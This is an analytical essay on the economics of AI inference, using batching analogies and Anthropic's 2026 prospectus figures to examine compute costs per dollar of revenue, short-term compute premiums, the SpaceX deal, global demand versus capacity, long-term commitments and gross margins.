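Batching is like firing pots in a kiln. An assembly worker fits a door to one car at a time, but a kiln heats hundreds of pots at once. The pots share the fuel needed to heat the kiln itself, just as the requests in a batch share each reading of the model's weights, so the cost per item falls as more are added. A potter with few customers can wait a week to fill the kiln, but a chatbot provider can hold a request for only a fraction of a second, so it needs many customers at the same time.

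### What the small buyer shares

The chips used for inference are mass-produced, so a person who buys one GPU shares the savings from making them in large numbers, just as the buyer of a single Model T did.

A home computer is at a greater disadvantage against a data centre than a private car is against a taxi. Most private cars stand idle for most of the day. A taxi company can keep its cars busier, but each car still carries only one party at a time and the company has to pay a driver, so many households prefer to own a car. A data centre can also keep its machines busier than a household can, but each of its GPUs can serve dozens of people at once, with only a small loss of speed for each.

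## Anthropic's 2026 accounts: growth when computing is scarce

A full rack of GPUs produces cheap tokens, but a fast-growing company has to keep finding more racks, which were hard to get in 2026. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what this can cost. The company has to publish its finances because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its *S-1/A-1*, the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, added third-quarter results.

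### Computing costs per dollar of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. But it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than the same computing on multi-year contracts. Anthropic also took a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching donations.

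The loss is poor evidence about the cost of inference, because Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion without the donation charge. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the adjusted operating margin, which also excludes staff pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%.

Spending on computing per dollar of revenue is a more useful measure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that it fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives total computing spending for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's Josh You puts spending in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The other figures in the table follow from these and from the growth rates Parekh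 reports.

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.78 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.71 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $0.58 |

Anthropic's computing bill rose by 33 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by about 80 cents between the second and third.

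Expensive short-term contracts could account for the whole change. The third-quarter figure would have stayed at 48 cents if Anthropic had paid $3.3 billion for its short-term computing instead of $5.0 billion, so a premium of only about 50% over long-term prices would be enough. Weaker demand may also have contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower revenue growth to stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of some Claude models, and mentions claims that summer is a slow season.

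### Why this is not a unit cost

Anthropic's computing bill covers training as well as inference, and the totals do not separate the two. The ratio in the table therefore has two parts:

Computing per dollar of revenue = (unit cost ÷ average price per million tokens) + (training cost ÷ revenue)

If inference cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue in both early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, training would have cost about $790 million in the earlier quarter and $980 million in the later one. The combined cost of training and inference per dollar of revenue would still have fallen from $2.51 to 48 cents, because Anthropic spread its training over 31 times as much revenue. Training costs probably rose by more than that. If they tripled, inference would have cost about 28 cents per dollar of revenue by mid-2026.

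Spreading the cost of training over more customers is a true economy of scale, like spreading the design cost of a chip, but it does not make each token cheaper to generate. It helps only companies that develop their own models, since a company that serves someone else's open model has no training cost to spread.

Inference cost per dollar of revenue, the first part of the ratio, can also change while unit cost stays the same. It falls if customers switch to a model with a higher profit margin and rises if Anthropic cuts its prices. Unit cost itself depends on the kind of request. Anthropic reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September. If the increase came from longer coding tasks, each token probably cost more to produce, because long conversations have large KV caches.

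Batching is unlikely to explain much of the improvement, because Anthropic was already far above the minimum efficient scale at the start. At $2 per GPU-hour, it spent enough on computing in early 2025 to rent about 3,000 racks of 72 GPUs. Even if only a twentieth of that went on inference, it could have rented about 150 racks, and one full rack is enough to run a large model efficiently. Larger models and a wide product range raise the minimum, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. More likely causes are better models that attracted more customers, more efficient software, newer chips and the spreading of training costs.

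### Paying more for the last chips

A large buyer can often negotiate a low price for computing by committing for years. But suppliers need time to build data centres, so a company whose demand grows faster than it planned has to buy whatever is available now. Suppose an operator rents 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each and can get more at short notice only for $6. The table assumes that every GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second and that rent is the only cost.

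| Extra GPUs needed at short notice | Average rent per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $0.56 |
| 10,000 | $2.36 | $0.66 |
| 50,000 | $3.33 | $0.93 |
| 100,000 | $4.00 | $1.11 |

The penalty depends on how fast the operator grows relative to its plans, not on its size. It is also much smaller than the penalty for failing to batch. Even after doubling its fleet in a hurry, the operator pays a tenth of the $11.11 that tokens cost on a $2-an-hour machine that serves one user at a time.

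Anthropic's largest known purchase of this kind was from SpaceX, which now runs the Colossus data centres. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Techopedia reports that the deal covers around 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power.

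If the fee covers only those GPUs, it comes to about $7.80 per GPU-hour, almost four times the $2 that Pope and Erdil use. That is above Microsoft's list price of $6.98 for an H100, even though a buyer of this size would normally expect a large discount. The true rate may be lower if the fee includes other chips, and some of the GPUs may be faster than an H100.

The full SpaceX fee is $3.75 billion a quarter. If Anthropic classes the contract as short-term because of the 90-day notice, the fee would account for three-quarters of the $5.0 billion. The timing is consistent with this, since the third quarter was the first with no reduced fee.

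SpaceX has gained from the scarcity. Parekh reports in an earlier article that its AI business drove its first profit since it listed its shares. Anthropic has kept buying, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, values its deals with SpaceX between May and October at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

Anthropic's size also helps it. Forlini describes software that moves Anthropic's work between Amazon's, Google's, NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, which the company says took years of significant investment. This lets Anthropic use capacity that a company whose software runs on only one kind of chip could not use. But a small provider that doubles from one rack to two needs only 72 more GPUs, and it can probably find them without taking over much of another company's data centre.

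### Demand and capacity

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that worldwide demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. The demand figure comes from the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers combined. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow about 2.9-fold a year.

Whether demand already exceeds capacity depends on the length of the requests. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens a second NVIDIA's newest GPUs could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6:

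| Prompt length | Output tokens a second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

It estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at the most enthusiastic companies. At that level, demand would be eight times the capacity for the longest prompts. At the lower figure and with short prompts, capacity was 100 times what the world needed, and demand would take more than four years to catch up.

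The estimate of demand growth is also rough. It counts tokens from both small and large models, and some of the growth happened because prices fell. Epoch AI cautions that more efficient models can increase demand by making new uses affordable, or let smaller models replace large ones.

A newer estimate makes the gap look narrower for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks. In November, Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. That gain comes from technical progress, which a small company can share in by buying the new chips. But 4.6-fold growth is less than half the tenfold growth in demand that Epoch AI estimated.

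Chip production shows no sign of suddenly catching up. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, while Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. Unless higher prices explain the whole difference, the company has been taking a larger share of the world's chips each year by outbidding other users.

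### Swapping a price risk for a demand risk

Anthropic is now trying to replace expensive short-term computing with long-term capacity. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the $895.4 billion would take about 22 years to spend.

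Part of the money is for Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide the sites and power and Anthropic leases the computers. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from the programme. If these come from lower prices for the same equipment, they are what Bain calls pecuniary economies.

The low price is worth having only if Anthropic can use the computers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. A long-term contract is cheaper than renting at short notice only if the operator needs the chips for more than a certain share of the contract:

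Break-even share = long-term price ÷ short-term price

With a long-term price of $2 and a short-term price of $7.80, a long-term contract breaks even if the operator needs the chips 26% of the time. If short-term computing costs only 50% more than long-term, the break-even share is 67%. A severe shortage therefore makes very large commitments reasonable, but they could become a burden if the shortage ended early. The formula assumes that the operator can always find chips at the short-term price, and it does not account for better chips that may appear during the contract.

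### Who keeps the savings

Customers received only a small part of Anthropic's gains in the third quarter. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been. The new models were also meant to be better, so customers may have gained more than this saving.

Anthropic cut its prices while it was paying more for computing, so prices were not simply following costs. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have put pressure on the company. DeepSeek, by contrast, more than doubled even its off-peak price in August. Epoch AI had predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive if demand outpaced capacity, but DeepSeek's increase alone does not show that a capacity shortage caused it.

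Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its service, is harder to measure. Subtracting the whole computing bill leaves 52% of revenue in the second quarter and about 41% in the third. That bill includes training, so the margin over the computing used for inference must have been higher. Before the accounts became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%, which looks low unless Anthropic has large direct costs besides computing.

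A high margin is weak evidence of economies of scale. Customers may pay well above cost because they prefer Claude to the alternatives. The developer of an open model has less protection from price competition, because any company with suitable machines can offer the same model for less.

Epoch AI compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which costs $4 per million output tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was priced 7.5 times as high, at $30. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is 50% and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs OpenAI $15 per million output tokens to run, 3.75 times as much as Kimi costs Moonshot. OpenAI's profit would then account for a factor of two in the price gap, and GPT-5.5's larger size would account for most of the rest.

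The guess about Moonshot is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own model of a GPU rack. At $2 per GPU-hour, a full rack running Kimi would cost about 10 cents per million output tokens with prompts of 8,000 tokens, and 33 cents with prompts of 25,000. The cost would reach about $4 only with prompts of 128,000 tokens, and Moonshot also charges for input. Either Moonshot makes a large profit on ordinary requests, or its machines handle far fewer requests at once or are much less efficient than the model assumes.

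Competition between providers of the same open model does not completely remove such gaps. For gpt-oss-120b, the most expensive provider charged about nine times as much as the cheapest, partly because some providers offered faster responses. But the lowest price limits what the others can charge customers who don't need the speed. Chip makers face less competition, and NVIDIA's operating profit is 67% of its revenue.

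Prices have fallen furthest for buyers who want a fixed level of quality. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Smaller models, better software and newer chips can all lower that price without any provider becoming larger. For example, GPT-4o was a better model than GPT-4 but launched at a sixth to a quarter of GPT-4's launch price.
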